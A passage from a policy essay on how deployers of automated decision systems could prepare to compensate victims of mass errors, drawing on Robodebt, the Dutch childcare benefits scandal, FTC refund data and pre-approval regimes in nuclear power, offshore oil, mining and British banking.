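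This error affects many customers at once, and it is in a scheme meant to repair mass errors. The regulator can correct it easily by changing one number, unless customers have already settled. Barclays had begun making early offers that customers could not reopen once they accepted (Norman, 2026, *Barclays begins motor finance payouts as FCA sets ground rules*). The regulator has asked the bank to pause these offers.

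The dispute suggests that a deployer could publish, before launch, the formula it would use to calculate compensation after a mass error. At that point, neither the deployer nor the people it decides about know who will be owed money. The lenders and customers fighting over the 17 percent figure, by contrast, can each work out how much they would gain or lose from a different one.

### Why most people never claim

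The FTC studied 149 American class action settlements and divided the number of claims in each by the number of people who had received a notice. The median rate was 9 percent. The rate fell to 4 percent when larger cases were given more weight, according to a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields. LexBlog reports that the median rate was highest, at 16 percent, among people who got a packet by post and lowest, at 3 percent, among those who got an e-mail.

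Requiring paperwork may reduce claims further. A study by another US agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found a median claims rate of 8 percent and a fall of nearly 90 percent when claimants had to supply documents, according to JD Supra. The FTC found no such link in its own sample. Settlements that require documents may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the requirement may not explain the whole fall.

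Many people don't understand settlement notices. In a randomised experiment, the FTC showed an online panel different versions of a settlement e-mail. Only 38 percent understood what the e-mail was when they saw it in an inbox, and 41 percent knew what they had to do to get their money. Leaving the amount out of the subject line improved understanding and made people more likely to say they would open the e-mail. An agency that wants to write "You are owed $900" at the top of its e-mail should probably test that first.

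Far more people get their money when they don't have to apply. The FTC runs refund programmes after winning or settling cases. The 2024 FTC Annual Report says that their success depends mainly on a reliable list of customers, with their contact details and what they spent. In 17 cases where the FTC finished a first round of payments in 2024, an average of 81 percent of people took the money. When people have to apply, usually 5 to 50 percent of those who might be eligible do so.

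Sending the money is also cheap. In 25 programmes that closed in 2024, the FTC returned an average of $127.58 per person and spent $5.79 on administration, excluding the cost of the legal case. Across all 25 programmes combined, 66 percent of people cashed a payment, though the rate in individual cases ranged from 38 to 97 percent.

If the invented agency sent payments to its 3,000 victims and 81 percent accepted, 2,430 would be paid. If it invited them to claim and 9 percent did, 270 would be paid. It could probably pay more than 81 percent of the victims who, like Ruth, still receive regular payments from it.

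Both sides of the debate over class actions recognize this problem. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer advocacy group, concluded from the FTC's figures that settlements should pay people without requiring them to file a claim whenever possible. Jones Day (2020), a law firm that often defends companies, found that class members received on average only 23 percent of the money in settlements that required claims.

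The two methods can work together. In 2025 Amazon agreed to refund $1.5 billion to Prime subscribers, partly through automatic payments and partly through claims, according to Top Class Actions (2025). The British car loan scheme also falls between the two. Lenders must write to customers who may be owed money, but those who have not complained must reply within six months to join. The regulator's estimates imply that lenders will keep about £2.5 billion because some customers won't take part.

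### What the better schemes had in common

Good records seem to matter most. They let the FTC send money without asking for claims, and they let the mortgage regulators pay four million people within months of giving up on individual reviews. Having the money is just as necessary, as the experience of Johns-Manville's victims shows. Paying without requiring claims reaches more people, but it depends on good records, so their effects are hard to separate.

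These cases give weaker support for an independent administrator than they seem to. The mortgage consultants were supposed to be independent, but the companies they were reviewing hired and paid them, and they finished very little. BP also paid for its claims facility, and in 2011 a judge told Feinberg, who ran it, to stop describing himself as independent of the company. The facility still paid people quickly. Lloyds' handling of its own complaints shows the risk of leaving claims to the company itself. In the BP case, it helped that an outsider checked the refusals afterwards, and a regulator could require that check whoever runs the scheme.

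This evidence comes from comparing a few cases that differ in size, money, law and type of harm. The FTC's e-mail experiment was controlled, but it measured what people said they would do with a hypothetical message. The agency could run a better test during a real repair by sending money immediately to a random half of the victims and inviting the other half to claim it. After 30 days, it would pay everyone who had not replied. Some people would wait a month for their money, which may be too long for someone behind on rent, so the test would suit small sums better than large ones.

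### An injury and a wrong decision

Some of these schemes handled much harder claims than a benefit agency usually would. An asbestos trust needs a diagnosis and evidence of where the person worked, and has to put a value on pain and a shortened life. The agency can calculate most of what it owes Ruth from its own records. Her arrears are exactly $800, so the agency has no reason to average them with anyone else's.

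Her other losses are more like those in an injury claim. The late fee is easy to prove, but the harm from four weeks without medicine may need a doctor's opinion, and if she had a heart attack in that time, the agency's administrative error would have led to a bodily injury. A sensible scheme would therefore pay exact arrears automatically, add a modest flat payment for ordinary costs and distress, and use assessors only for people who report worse harm. Since few people respond to letters, the agency should also telephone those who, judging by its records, were most at risk, such as people with serious illnesses.

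A wrongly rejected job applicant has no arrears to calculate. Suppose a faulty screening tool turned away 100 people for five jobs that each paid $10,000 a year more than the applicants earned elsewhere. If all had an equal chance, each lost a 5 percent chance of a job, worth $500 for the first year. Paying everyone $500 would cost the employer the right total, but 95 of the applicants would not have got a job anyway, and the other five would each be $9,500 short. Individual assessment can't identify those five, because no file records whom the employer would have hired.

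## Two government repair programmes: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

Australia and the Netherlands both demanded large sums from people, many of whom owed little or nothing, and both had to build a repair programme after the harm was done. Once Australia began paying refunds, it returned most of the money within four months, but it will still be paying for people's other losses in 2028. The Netherlands took about five years to decide who its victims were. In June 2026 a newspaper reported that nearly half the people the Netherlands had compensated were not victims.

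### How averaging created a debt

Australians on many benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because their payments depended on them. In July 2015 the government began checking these reports against tax records. The government's software took a person's income over a longer period and divided it evenly into fortnights, as Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved the first Robodebt settlement.

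Suppose a student, Mia, earns A$1,000 a fortnight in a café for the first half of the year. She has no work in the second half, so she claims a benefit for 13 fortnights. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and that claimants lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$100. Mia correctly reports that she is earning nothing and gets the full A$600.

Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights and assumes that she earned A$500 in each. On that assumption, her benefit should have been

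*600 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$400*

a fortnight. The software concludes that the government overpaid her by A$200 thirteen times and that she owes A$2,600. In fact she owes nothing. Her tax record was right and so were her reports, but an average over the year can't show what she earned in a particular fortnight. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

Mia would first have got a letter asking her to confirm or correct the figures. If she couldn't explain the difference, the system treated the average as fact. Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The government could then take the money from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and also used private debt collectors.

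### Five years of warnings

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme started. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, draws on the findings of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the department had advised that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March, the proposal going to cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

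Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned publicly about income averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. By the end of May that year, a tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government did not change the system or appeal to a court that could have settled the question for everyone. It did not concede a test case until November 2019.

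By then it had wrongly asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* (2025) reports that the Royal Commission found the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

A drill that timed how quickly staff noticed a planted fault would not have prevented this, because staff had noticed the real one. The people who knew about it either couldn't stop the scheme or chose not to. A more useful rule might have required that once a tribunal had rejected a method, say, three times, the department either suspend it or appeal.

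### Refunds in months, compensation in years

The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund everything it had collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Refunds began on 27 July. By the time it settled the first class action that November, it had returned A$707.9 million, or 94 percent of the total. It also cancelled the unpaid debts.

The government could refund people this fast because it knew how much it had taken from each of them and did not try to work out what each really owed. Some claimants had been overpaid benefits, even if averaging couldn't prove it, and the government argued this in court while it was sending out refunds. Recalculating every debt first would have meant asking hundreds of thousands of people for old payslips again.

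Even so, eight months passed between the conceded test case and the first refund. The records existed, but nobody had sorted them to show which debts were affected, so the government needed a large programme to identify them. Both sides in the class action said they realised only around June 2020 that the class contained several kinds of case, including debts the agency had later recalculated from real payslips.

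The first settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, added A$112 million, including legal costs. Most of this was interest, which the government could calculate from how much it had taken and how long it had kept the money. An accounting firm checked the results, and nobody had to register. About 394,000 people qualified, so the average payment was less than A$300.

Distress was much harder to compensate. No government database recorded who had lost sleep, borrowed from relatives or become ill. The legal claim also looked weak. Murphy doubted that the government had owed these people a duty of care. He saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" was more likely.

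The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two victims applied in September 2024 to reopen the settlement. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs.

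People who had repaid money on an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who had repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had repaid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with limits of A$20,000 for distress and similar losses and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* states that injury claims would need support from a medical practitioner. Some bereaved relatives can also claim.

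The new settlement required people to register, and only about 34 percent of the class did. That is well above the usual rate in American class actions, but many of those who did not register had received money automatically from the first settlement. One objector pointed out that vulnerable people might not realise they now had to register.

But automatically paying A$1,750 to everyone who qualified for the first settlement would have cost about A$690 million, exceeding the budget and leaving nothing for the people with the worst losses. Smaller automatic payments, with individual assessment for serious harm, might have reached more people within the same budget.

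About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The administration budget comes to A$480 per registrant. Gordon Legal, the law firm running the scheme, already had about 70 trained paralegals from the registration stage. Beach heard that the firm should finish paying individual claims by the end of July 2028, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives mid-2028 as the expected start of those payments. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027.

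The amount left for victims is still in dispute. The company that funded the case wanted A$71.25 million of the compensation, and Beach allowed it A$35 million. The company is challenging that decision, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

The government also needed a new law, because compensation for a false benefit debt might otherwise have counted as income and reduced the recipient's benefit. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a bill to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Parliament passed the bill in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

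SBS News puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and all the wrongly asserted debts, so it probably includes about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected.

### Law, officials and an algorithm

The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and can reclaim the money if they turn out not to qualify. Over many years, the tax authority reclaimed far too much and treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had no single fault like Robodebt's averaging.

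Much of the damage came from a harsh reading of the law. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, she could lose the benefit for the whole year. For example, if she received €12,000 and had to pay €1,000 herself, but had receipts for only €900, the tax authority could demand back the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this approach until October 2019.

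Dutch officials made the harm worse by stopping payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used. They also denied ordinary repayment plans to people they labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence. The state later had to decide which parents officials had treated with bias. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, it looked for five signs: stopping a benefit without assessing the individual case, demanding too many documents, running a "zero tolerance" investigation, failing to ask for missing information, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

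The algorithm had a narrower role. From 2013 the tax authority used it to score applications for the risk of error and send the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. Its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory.

The model affected whom officials checked, but it did not calculate what anyone owed. A parent with a low score could still be caught in a group investigation, and a high score would have done much less harm under a milder law. The scandal is therefore weaker evidence about AI errors than people sometimes assume, but it is better evidence about repair, because the state had to find victims whose harm had no single cause.

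### Five years of assessments

The Dutch cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the victims and expected there to be several thousand. Parents had to apply and could receive €30,000 after a quick first check. A full assessment then covered each year of their benefits, and a caseworker listened to their account of what had happened.

The Dutch finance ministry's progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) sets out how the state calculated compensation. For material damage, parents got 25 percent of the amount they had wrongly lost. They also got €500 for each half-year their problems had lasted, and the minimum total was €30,000. For a parent who had lost €4,000 and had problems for ten years, these two items would come to €11,000. Adding the €4,000 itself would bring the total to €15,000, half the minimum.

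The applications arrived much faster than staff could assess them. The staff figures in the table come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch lower house.

| End of year | Applications so far | Full assessments finished so far | Full-time staff the next January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 | 1,092 |
| 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 1,460 |
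| 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 2,122 |
| 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 | 2,320 |
| 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 1,562 |

The 2021 figures for applications and assessments are from early December, and the finished cases include people who withdrew.

The organisation had started with 420 full-time staff in January 2021. Even in 2024, its busiest year, it finished only about ten full assessments per full-time post, whereas one person checking a simple benefit error might manage twenty files a day. The figure of ten understates the staff's work, because they also handled objections, prepared files and ran schemes for other family members.

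By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Of these, it had rejected 14,805 at the first check and recognised them only after the full assessment. If the later decisions were right, about a third of all recognised victims initially got the wrong answer. Another 5,286 parents gave up after failing the first check, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded.

The Dutch programme had cost about €6.9 billion, of which about €1.7 billion was the main compensation. Only part of the rest was overhead, because the programme also paid off parents' debts, funded help from municipalities, and made payments to children and former partners.

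Parents who waited too long for a decision could ask a court to set a deadline, with a penalty if the state missed it. Courts set 17,937 such deadlines, and the state missed 14,083 of them, or 79 percent. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties were no longer an effective incentive. A penalty can speed up an agency that has been slow by choice, but it can't add trained caseworkers.

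Other stages also had backlogs. Staff had to black out private information in files that could exceed a thousand pages, and in 2025 preparing a parent's file took 91 days on average. At the end of that year, 8,703 objections were pending.

The slowest part was compensation for losses beyond the standard amounts, such as a lost home or business. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for it, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total. The original committee for these claims would have needed at least another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving parents to two faster routes that rely more on standard amounts.

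One of these, run by a foundation, had a target of 14,000 settlements a year. The government dropped that target as unrealistic, and the aim for 2026 is 4,650. The other had produced about 75 signed settlements after half a year. The government still hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. In its letter to parliament, the ministry admitted that the system for these claims could not scale up to the number of victims and had therefore failed to comply with the law.

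### Compensation for people who were not victims

The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the people who received compensation had not been victims, citing seven people closely involved as well as internal e-mails and memos (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

The dispute is about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. If it had not, the state treated them as victims of bias, because they had had no chance to respond. The tax authority had records of the letters it had sent, and officials warned from the beginning that many of the parents treated as victims had received one.

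According to NRC's sources, successive state secretaries knew about the records but blocked their use in assessments. Some people assumed the records were incomplete, and some thought checking them would not suit a programme meant to make up for years of distrust. Government auditors confirmed earlier in 2026 that the records existed and saw no reason to doubt their accuracy.

If NRC is right, the state paid at least €600 million to people who did not qualify. State secretary Sandra Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She told parliament that the records show only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, and that a missing letter was never enough to make someone a victim. She said the state would have to repeat every full assessment to find out how many parents it had wrongly recognised as victims. She refused to do this because it would frighten parents and delay the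 remaining work. The state had also promised not to reopen their cases or take back the money.

Palmen is right that posting a letter doesn't prove anyone had treated the parent fairly. But the state could estimate how many assessments were wrong without repeating them all. Independent assessors could re-examine 400 random cases, using the letter records and the accounts parents have already given, with a guarantee that nobody would lose money. That would estimate the share of wrong payments to within about five percentage points.

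NRC's finding also makes the 14,805 reversals harder to interpret. Some of those parents were probably victims whom a hurried first check had missed. Others may have been correctly rejected at first and later accepted because nobody looked up their letters. The ministry now uses the letter records in objections and appeals, so a parent who contests a refusal may face evidence that nobody checked for parents accepted earlier.

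### What planning could have changed

Australia could identify its victims by how it had calculated their debts. The Netherlands defined its victims partly by how officials had behaved, so identifying them often required reading a file and hearing from the parent. This probably explains more of the difference in speed than administrative skill does. Australia became slow too when it had to compensate people for distress, which also varies from person to person.

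The two countries also took different risks with overpayment. Australia refunded some people who may have owed part of the money, but each refund was limited to what the government had taken. The Dutch paid at least €30,000 however small the loss, so paying someone who didn't qualify was expensive. Flat payments always overpay some people, but checking who qualifies matters much more when the payment is large.

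Both governments could have prepared for part of this. Australia could have marked every debt that relied on averaging, agreed a formula for interest, and passed a standing law to protect compensation from tax and income tests. The Dutch tax authority could have kept each parent's letters, replies and the reason for stopping the benefit in one file, and decided in advance what those records would be evidence of. It could also have tested the first check on a few hundred parents and compared the results with full assessments before relying on it.

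Planning would have been less likely to produce enough staff. At ten assessments per post each year, the 420 people who worked for the Dutch programme in January 2021 could have handled about 4,200 parents a year. That rate would have been reasonable for several thousand victims, but assessing everyone who applied would have taken more than sixteen years. The programme could therefore have passed a capacity test based on the government's own estimate.

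A repair plan would not have made the Australian government listen to its lawyers either. Beach thinks automation makes this problem worse, because ministers can take large risks with a system while other people suffer the consequences. He expects the dangers to be at least as great with generative AI. Victims of an opaque model would be harder to find than people whose debts all came from averaging.

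Neither government was short of money. The Dutch programme returned part of its 2025 budget unspent while thousands of parents were waiting for decisions on their objections. Australia has set aside A$475 million for Robodebt victims, but those who asked for an individual assessment will probably wait until at least mid-2028.

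## Industries that must prove they can repair harm before they operate

Requiring proof in advance helps only if the test is good, and a test based on a forecast like the Dutch one would have proved little. Some industries have had decades to learn how well their own tests work, though none has to prove exactly what an AI deployer would. Nuclear plants prepare to get people out of danger, mines put up money to clean the land, and British banks must show that they can restore a service after a breakdown.

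### Nuclear power

An American nuclear plant can't operate without an emergency plan. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, introduced this condition in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, and applied it to plants already running as well as new ones. Under the current rule, in eCFR's *Emergency plans*, the NRC may not issue a first operating licence until it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken".

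To get that finding, the applicant has to show that it has enough staff on every shift, explain how it would warn the public and estimate how long an evacuation would take. The NRC assesses the plant's plan, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews those of the surrounding state and local governments. FEMA relies mainly on reading the plans, but they are also tested in exercises. Local governments within ten miles must take part in an exercise with the plant at least every two years, according to rules reproduced by CustomsMobile. The operator has to correct any faults the exercise reveals, and the NRC can fine it or shut down the reactor if preparations are inadequate.

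The regulator can let a new plant run at up to 5 percent of its power before anyone has reviewed the plans for the surrounding area. An AI rule could similarly let a deployer use its model on 5 percent of cases while it prepared for the full drill.

The rule also has looser parts. An applicant that falls short can argue that the gaps don't matter for its plant, or that other compelling reasons justify letting it operate. In 1992 the Virginia Electric Power Company asked to test its plan every two years instead of every year, arguing that the annual exercise was only one of many signs of readiness. The NRC changed the rule in 1996 to make exercises less frequent.

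It is hard to say how well the plans would work, because no American reactor accident since 1980 has forced the public to evacuate.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of each nuclear site buy private liability cover, now $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the scheme has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. With 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers come to about $15.5 billion, and a possible 5 percent surcharge takes the total past $16 billion. In return, the law caps the owners' liability. The insurance has been tested, but only on a small scale.

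After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers had money available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced families their living expenses and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend. They also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of insurance available at the time. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

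That accident cost people outside the plant little. Japan's compensation payments for the 2011 Fukushima disaster already total several times the value of the whole American pool.

### Oil spill plans

American rules require offshore oil companies to give the federal regulator a spill response plan that describes a worst case and lists the equipment they would use. BP's approved plan for the Gulf of Mexico assumed a blowout of 250,000 barrels a day and listed skimmers that could supposedly recover almost 492,000, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the well initially released about 60,000 barrels a day. By the plan's figures, BP had eight times the skimming capacity it needed, but skimmers removed about 3 percent of the oil.

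The problem was how the industry and its regulators measured capacity. They assumed that a skimmer would recover oil at 20 percent of its maximum pumping rate. But skimmers can only recover oil they reach, and a five-mile safety zone kept most of them away from the well. *How Much is Enough?*, by Caplis, an official of the offshore safety regulator, traces this measure to the years after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989. Nobody had since checked it against a spill as big as the ones in the plans.

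The most effective equipment was not in the plan. Engineers designed and fitted it after the blowout, and it captured about 17 percent of the oil at the well. IADC's *BP's Role*, an archived text from the national commission on the spill, adds that BP's only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well. The regulations called for companies to plan for a 30-day blowout, but BP did not finish the relief well until September, almost five months after the explosion.

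Outsiders had done little to check the plan. The Coast Guard, which would direct the response to any spill, had never reviewed it, and the plan did not explain how BP had arrived at 250,000 barrels. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reports that the plan included walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the local wildlife and named as an expert a professor who had died in 2005. Other oil companies were similarly careless. The regulator approved plans from five companies. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, each plan ran to more than 500 pages and used the same reassuring language, and four of them mentioned walruses.

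The government's own plans were no better. The one for south-east Louisiana assumed a blowout of at most 20,000 barrels a day, and some for the Gulf coast still had sections marked "To Be Developed".

Offshore operators also needed a certificate showing that they could pay for a spill, but the law did not require proof of more than $150 million. BP could afford the far larger sum it committed to compensation because it was one of the largest companies in the world. A small driller with the same certificate would probably have gone bankrupt.

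### Clean-up bonds for mines

Since 2001, anyone who wants to mine gold, copper or similar minerals on land managed by the US Bureau of Land Management has had to submit a clean-up plan with a cost estimate, and provide a bond or other guarantee for the full amount, before digging. The bureau can claim the money if the company doesn't restore the land, and can suspend a mine that breaks the rules.

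From 1981, the bureau could demand guarantees from larger mines, but it rarely did so during the 1980s. From 1990, it required them more often but generally capped them at $2,000 an acre for mining, regardless of the clean-up cost.

GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2005) reports that the bureau identified 48 operations that had stopped without cleaning up since it began requiring guarantees. The bureau had cost estimates for 43 of them, totalling about $136 million. Guarantees covered $69 million of this and other sources $10.6 million, leaving $56.4 million unfunded. The guarantees were inadequate at 25 of the 48 operations. Some companies had never provided one, even after the bureau tried to make them. Other guarantees were smaller than the latest cost estimate, or the firms that issued them had gone bankrupt.

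These figures come only from mines that companies abandoned, so they make the system look worse than it is. A guarantee also works when a company cleans up to get its money back. GAO's *Federal Land Management* (1987) concluded that guarantees led operators to restore land in national forests.

Coverage has since improved, at least by the bureau's own estimates. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2019) reports that the bureau held over $3 billion in guarantees, only about $11 million less than it thought necessary. The US Forest Service held another $251 million, but GAO couldn't tell whether that was enough because the cost estimates were in more than 500 paper files spread across 14 states. The Forest Service has since added the missing information to its database.

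An agency with good records can still understate a shortfall. In 2007 the bureau put the gap between guarantees and costs at 52 mines at about $28 million, while GAO's *Hardrock Mining* put it at $61 million. The bureau had compared total guarantees with total costs, so a surplus at one mine offset a gap at another, even though the bureau couldn't spend one mine's bond on another.

Coal companies can sometimes operate without putting up money or collateral, because federal law allows states to accept a "self-bond", which is the company's own promise to pay, based on its finances. The promise is worth least when the company goes bankrupt, which is when the state needs it. By then, few insurers would sell the company a replacement bond. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

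### Practice recalls for food

Food companies prepare for recalls, which are closer to finding the victims of a wrong decision. American manufacturers whose products carry certain hazards must have a written recall plan that explains how they would notify customers, check that the recall was working and dispose of the food. Inspectors can ask to see the plan. Canada goes further and requires most food businesses to run a practice recall every year. Staff typically choose a batch and try to trace all of it, often against a deadline.

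This tests a company's records well but doesn't test what its customers do. In 2023 some Dollar Tree stores kept selling lead-contaminated applesauce pouches for weeks after the recall began. A housing office could likewise keep acting on a benefit agency's error after the agency sends a correction.

### British banks

The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires banks and other large financial firms in Britain to identify their important services and decide how much disruption to each one their customers could tolerate. A bank might decide that people can go without access to their money for at most one day. The firm then has to show that it could restore each service within the limit it set after a "severe but plausible" disruption, such as losing a key supplier or having its data corrupted. It must repeat the tests regularly, after any material change to the business, and after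 fixing weaknesses that an earlier test revealed.

The firm writes its own assessment, its board approves it, and the regulator can ask to see it and order changes. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish the groundwork. A year later, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported that firms had made good progress but that many would still struggle to stay within their limits in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyber attack or a major supplier failure. Firms had invested in backups that nobody can alter and in standby data centres.

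According to Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, the regulator criticised firms that claimed in their assessments that they could recover from any scenario but had no evidence that they had tested this properly. Others had plans for communicating with customers in a crisis but had never tested them.

These rules could easily extend to wrong decisions, but for now they mainly protect access to services. A bank whose lending model wrongly refused 3,000 people would still meet them if it had the model running again within the hour.

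Britain also considered making some firms hold money for compensation. Between 2016 and 2022, the national compensation scheme paid out nearly £760 million for bad advice from investment advisers that had failed, and 95 percent of this was for advice from just 75 firms, according to the FCA's *Personal investment firms that give bad advice to hold capital for redress*. Other firms funded the payouts through a levy. The regulator's *Capital deduction for redress* (2023) proposed that advisers estimate what they might owe, set aside capital to cover it and, if they had too little, stop disposing of their assets.

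The FCA dropped its plan to make advisers set aside money for redress in advance on 11 December 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA confirms it will not take forward capital deduction for redress proposals* (2025). The regulator said that wider changes to the advice market had altered its priorities. Advisers must still deal with what they owe customers, and the regulator says it will challenge new applicants about their liabilities, but no equivalent rule replaced the proposal.

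### What compulsory insurance changed

Most of this evidence comes from observing single industries without a comparison group. Two studies of compulsory insurance come much closer to showing cause and effect, but neither examines emergency plans or exercises.

In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage that their assets couldn't cover. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by comparing firms that it affected differently. Under the rule, small firms caused substantially less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and some high-cost drilling stopped.

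Shavell worries that financial requirements keep out parties that ought to be able to operate. The Texas rule did shrink small firms, but much of the business they lost was probably profitable only because someone else would bear the cost of an accident. The same may not be true of a small charity with a good model. An insurer can look up a driller's safety record, but it might charge the charity a high premium just because the model is new and the charity has no record to show.

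The other study concerns petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into the soil and water. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared state funds with private insurance as ways to pay for clean-ups. Switching to private insurance cut the frequency of leaks by more than 20 percent, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in one state over eight years. Insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak.

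Both findings are about preventing harm. Neither shows that victims were paid sooner or that companies could repair damage any better, so they support financial assurance more than they support drills. They also suggest that it matters who provides the money, since petrol station owners had cover under both systems but only the insurers charged careless owners more.

### Plans that reassure

BP's spill plan is the best argument against requiring proof in advance. The plan met the rules and assumed a spill four times as large as the real one, but it still failed almost completely. It may have done harm if it made officials more comfortable about approving deepwater wells. Regulators may ask fewer questions when they have a long plan on file, and a company may trust a plan because it paid consultants to write it.

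However, BP never had to demonstrate the capacity it listed. When a rule requires a company to rehearse its plan, the plan can fail before anyone gets hurt. In 1986 the owner of the new Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island had to rehearse its emergency plan. Its staff responded slowly to simulated road accidents on the evacuation routes, and a licensing board later ruled that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws. The company could fix some of these and try again. British firms have also used test results to decide what to repair.

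An exercise achieves little if nobody acts on the result. The Coast Guard's review team found that, before 2010, the Coast Guard had failed to apply many important lessons from earlier spills and exercises. The power to suspend operations gives a company a reason to fix a fault by a particular date, but only if the regulator will use it. The Bureau of Land Management could suspend operations at mines, yet some mines still operated without guarantees.

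BP's plan also shows that stating a worst case isn't enough. Its worst-case figure was more than large enough, but BP used an untested formula to estimate what its equipment would achieve. A deployer could make the same mistake by claiming that 50 staff who can each check 20 files a day can repair 1,000 cases a day. The slow pace of the Dutch childcare programme shows how far off such an estimate can be. A regulator should count the repairs that staff finish during the exercise, and have someone other than the deployer pick the cases.

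A guarantee's reliability also depends on who checks that it is large enough and who holds the money. For the same guarantees, GAO calculated a shortfall more than twice as large as the mining bureau's. A coal company's self-bond may have the same face value as a bank deposit, but it is the company's own promise to pay, so only the deposit remains if the company goes bankrupt.

### Adapting the test to AI decisions

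Repairing wrong decisions is easier to rehearse than responding to most industrial accidents. BP couldn't release 60,000 barrels of oil a day into the Gulf to test its skimmers, and a nuclear plant can't evacuate a whole county every two years for a drill. The hypothetical benefit agency can run its drill with its own staff on a copy of its software. The drill wouldn't reproduce the evictions and untreated illness that wrong decisions can cause, but it would test much more of the actual work than an oil company's or a nuclear plant's drill can.

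The harm is also more often repairable. An evacuation plan can only limit how many people a radiation release injures, whereas the agency can pay most of its victims the money they should have had. This makes proof of repair more useful, but it weakens the case for a rule as strict as a nuclear licence, especially for small deployers. Even the nuclear rule drops its requirements for the surrounding area if the emergency zone ends at the plant's fence. A firm that screens 200 job applicants a month could reasonably face a lighter test than a ministry.

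Estimating how much money to set aside is harder. An engineer can survey a mine and price the earth-moving, although the mining figures show that these estimates go out of date. The cost of a mass error depends on how many decisions it affects and how long it lasts, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose a private insurer makes 10,000 decisions a day and would owe each victim $1,700 ($800 in missed payments and $900 for other losses). A fault that affected 1 percent of decisions for 30 days would cost it $5.1 million. If the fault affected 3 percent and lasted 60 days, the insurer would owe $30.6 million, even if the longer delay didn't increase any victim's loss.

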